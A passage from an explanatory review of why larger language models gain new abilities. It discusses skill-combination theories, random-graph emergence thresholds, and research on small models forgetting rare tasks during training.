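This proposal gives storage capacity a more direct role than any of the others. It fits less well with what Liu and colleagues found about superposition, since their small models had a direction for every token, including rare ones, but the directions interfered with each other. However, Liu and colleagues measured tokens, and a model could represent every word while lacking many of the skills that use those words.

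### Combining skills

A store of skills allows far more combinations than any training text could cover. A thousand skills can form about 8 trillion different sets of five. At 50 words per example, a text that illustrated each set once would be about 400 trillion words long. A model that could handle most of these sets could not have learned each one separately.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) conclude that competence at combinations of basic skills emerges at nearly the same model scale as competence at the basic skills themselves. Their framework treats language as a graph that links each passage of text to the skills needed to understand it, and relates a model's prediction loss to its competence at those skills.

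A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose every passage requires five skills, and a model handles 90% of passages in new text. Most new passages combine skills in ways the training text did not, so the model must handle about 90% of the combinations in new text. Scaling laws describe how well models predict new text, so a model that follows them is already generalising to new combinations. Arora and Goyal call this slingshot generalization, because it appears to exceed what the usual theory of learning would allow.

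The argument takes the scaling laws as given, so it doesn't explain how a network combines skills. It also assumes that the skills in a passage are a random mixture. In real text, some skills often appear together and others rarely do. For example, metaphor is common in poems about grief but rare in tax returns. A model could therefore handle common combinations well and rare ones badly, with little effect on its average loss.

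In the Skill-Mix test, a model must write a short passage on a randomly chosen topic, using several randomly chosen skills. With enough skills, the model is unlikely to have seen the same combination before. But a passage can contain a metaphor in one clause and a logical deduction in the next without either depending on the other. In a two-hop question, the second step depends on the result of the first, so a good Skill-Mix score would not by itself show that a model can chain facts.

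Karmim and colleagues' negative results do not contradict the theory. Where their training text stated each fact separately, a model could predict the text well without combining two facts, so its low loss did not indicate whether it could answer two-hop questions.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a different graph and gets a much more abrupt change. Its points are skills, with links between random pairs of them, and a model can combine a set of skills if paths of links connect them all. If the average skill has d links, the share of skills that belong to the largest connected group, γ, satisfies a standard equation for random graphs:

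γ = 1 − e^(−dγ)

In a very large graph, γ is zero until the average skill has one link. It then climbs to 58% at an average of 1.5 links, 80% at two and 94% at three. The probability that five skills can all be combined is at least γ⁵, which is 7%, 32% and 74% at those three averages.

This proposal comes closer than any other to the idea that new behaviour results from a growing store of associations. Links accumulate one by one, and past a certain point most of the store becomes connected. The threshold comes from the links, so it would exist under any scoring rule. The theory's weakness is its assumption that a model can follow any path that exists. The models trained by Balesni and colleagues had stored both links between Russ and his wife's birthplace, but they could not get from Russ to the birthplace without first writing down who his wife was.

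### Keeping a rare skill

Okawa and colleagues assume in their toy model that a network never forgets an ability. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found that small models repeatedly forget rare abilities, and they attribute part of larger models' advantage to this forgetting.

They begin with a well-known formula for a model's loss:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

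N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. With unlimited data, the last term disappears but the middle one remains. At a published value of α, about 0.46, having a tenth as many parameters makes this term 2.9 times as large. Huang and colleagues say the formula may not hold with unlimited data. If it does, there is something in the text that the smaller model won't learn however long it trains.

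To find out what that might be, they trained simple networks on 32 tasks at once, some of which appeared much less often than others. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to that task

Suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and has three features with importance 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their utilities are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.18. A second task makes up the other 10%, and its most important feature has importance 1, so its utility is only 0.1. A network with room for three features will learn all three from the common task, including the minor one, and nothing about the rare task. With room for a fourth, it will also learn the rare task's most important feature.

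This resembles the quantization model, in which networks learn rare skills last, but here the rare tasks failed because they had to share the network with common ones. Every network could learn each task when trained on it alone. Each example changes the weights a little, and examples of a common task keep shifting the weights toward that task while the network still has more of it to learn. In a narrow network, these updates erase what the network learned from the last rare example, so it has to start again at the next one. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. A wide network masters the common tasks almost completely, after which their examples hardly change the weights, and the network can build on its earlier progress on the rare task.

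To isolate the effect of forgetting, they withheld a rare task for a number of steps and then presented all the missing examples together. This lengthened the gaps between examples without changing the total number. Longer gaps reduced what every network retained, but narrow networks lost far more than wide ones. Retention therefore did not depend only on how frequent the task was.

### From toy networks to language models

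Huang and colleagues then trained five language models, with roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They used the design and training data of OLMo, an open family of models. They mixed examples of two invented tasks into the text. Both tasks used 100 random words, to which the researchers had secretly assigned the numbers 0 to 99. One task was to compare two of the numbers. For example, the sequence "address analyze pony" meant that "address" had a lower number than "analyze", because "pony" stood for "true". The other task was to add two of the numbers, starting again from 0 after 99.

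No text stated the numbers, so a model could learn the hidden order only from examples. The researchers trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested on the other half. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch of training text to one in every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks from much less frequent examples than smaller ones did, and they answered correctly on pairs they had never seen. On the addition task, only larger models with frequent enough examples showed grokking. The models also represented the hidden order of the words as a single direction in the first layer, and this direction was clearer in larger models. The larger models had therefore formed something abstract that the smaller ones had not, although both were trained on the same text.

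The researchers also looked for the interference directly. For the parts of the network that handled the comparison task, they calculated which change in the weights would help the task most and compared it with the changes that ordinary text was causing. In a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.10 and varied widely, so ordinary text kept disturbing the weights that the task relied on. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the similarity was almost exactly zero, so ordinary text disturbed those weights very little.

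This experiment is better evidence for an effect of size than most comparisons between models, because all the models were trained on the same text and all but the smallest had 16 layers. The researchers enlarged the models mainly by making them wider, so depth cannot explain the differences among the four larger models.

It also gives a different reason why small models fail. In the simple version of the hypothesis, a small model lacks the room to store an abstract association. Here, it loses scattered examples before a rule can form. Room still matters because spare width protects the examples from being overwritten, but the model needs it during learning as well as for storing the finished rule. A developer could therefore also help a small model by showing it the examples more often, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient than building a larger one.

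Huang and colleagues regard memorisation as a step towards abstraction. This seems to conflict with the results of Morris and colleagues, whose models began to generalise only when they ran out of room to memorise. The two findings could apply to patterns that appear at different frequencies in training. A model may keep memorising a very frequent pattern until it runs out of room, whereas it needs to retain examples of a rare pattern long enough to compare them. Huang and colleagues suggest that frequent tasks may behave differently, but they did not test this.

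If practice at combining facts is rare in ordinary text, retention could also explain why larger models are better at combining them. Karmim and colleagues' models needed such practice, and Allen-Zhu found that only his largest transformers clearly beat guessing on two-hop questions after ordinary training. A larger model might learn to combine facts from scattered examples that a smaller one keeps forgetting, but nobody has tested this directly. Huang and colleagues' tasks required a single step, and their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model. They present their account as one of several that may all be partly true, alongside differences in what models can represent and how efficiently they learn.

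### Which routes need concepts

A model's chance of completing any sequence of steps correctly is the product of its chances of getting each step right. If it gets each word of a 20-word quotation right 95% of the time, it will recite the whole quotation correctly 36% of the time. At 99% per word, that rises to 82%. To someone who checks only complete quotations, the model will seem to have learned the quotation suddenly, although it may have stored only which word follows which.

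The quantization model doesn't depend on concepts either, because a quantum can be anything that helps predict text, including a stock phrase. Retention would help a model remember a rarely printed telephone number as well as a rare idea. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment, retention came before the abstraction, so it may be part of how concept associations form.

To combine a skill with others it never appeared with in training, a model must have stored that skill in a form that doesn't depend on the contexts where it was learned, which is close to the definition of a concept association. Chaining skills also requires that the result of one can serve as the starting point for the next. A model could store more and more word patterns without becoming able to combine or chain skills in these ways.

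Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the compositionality gap shrank with model size in Llama 3. Knowing more facts would not by itself shrink the gap, so the larger models had also become better at combining facts they knew.
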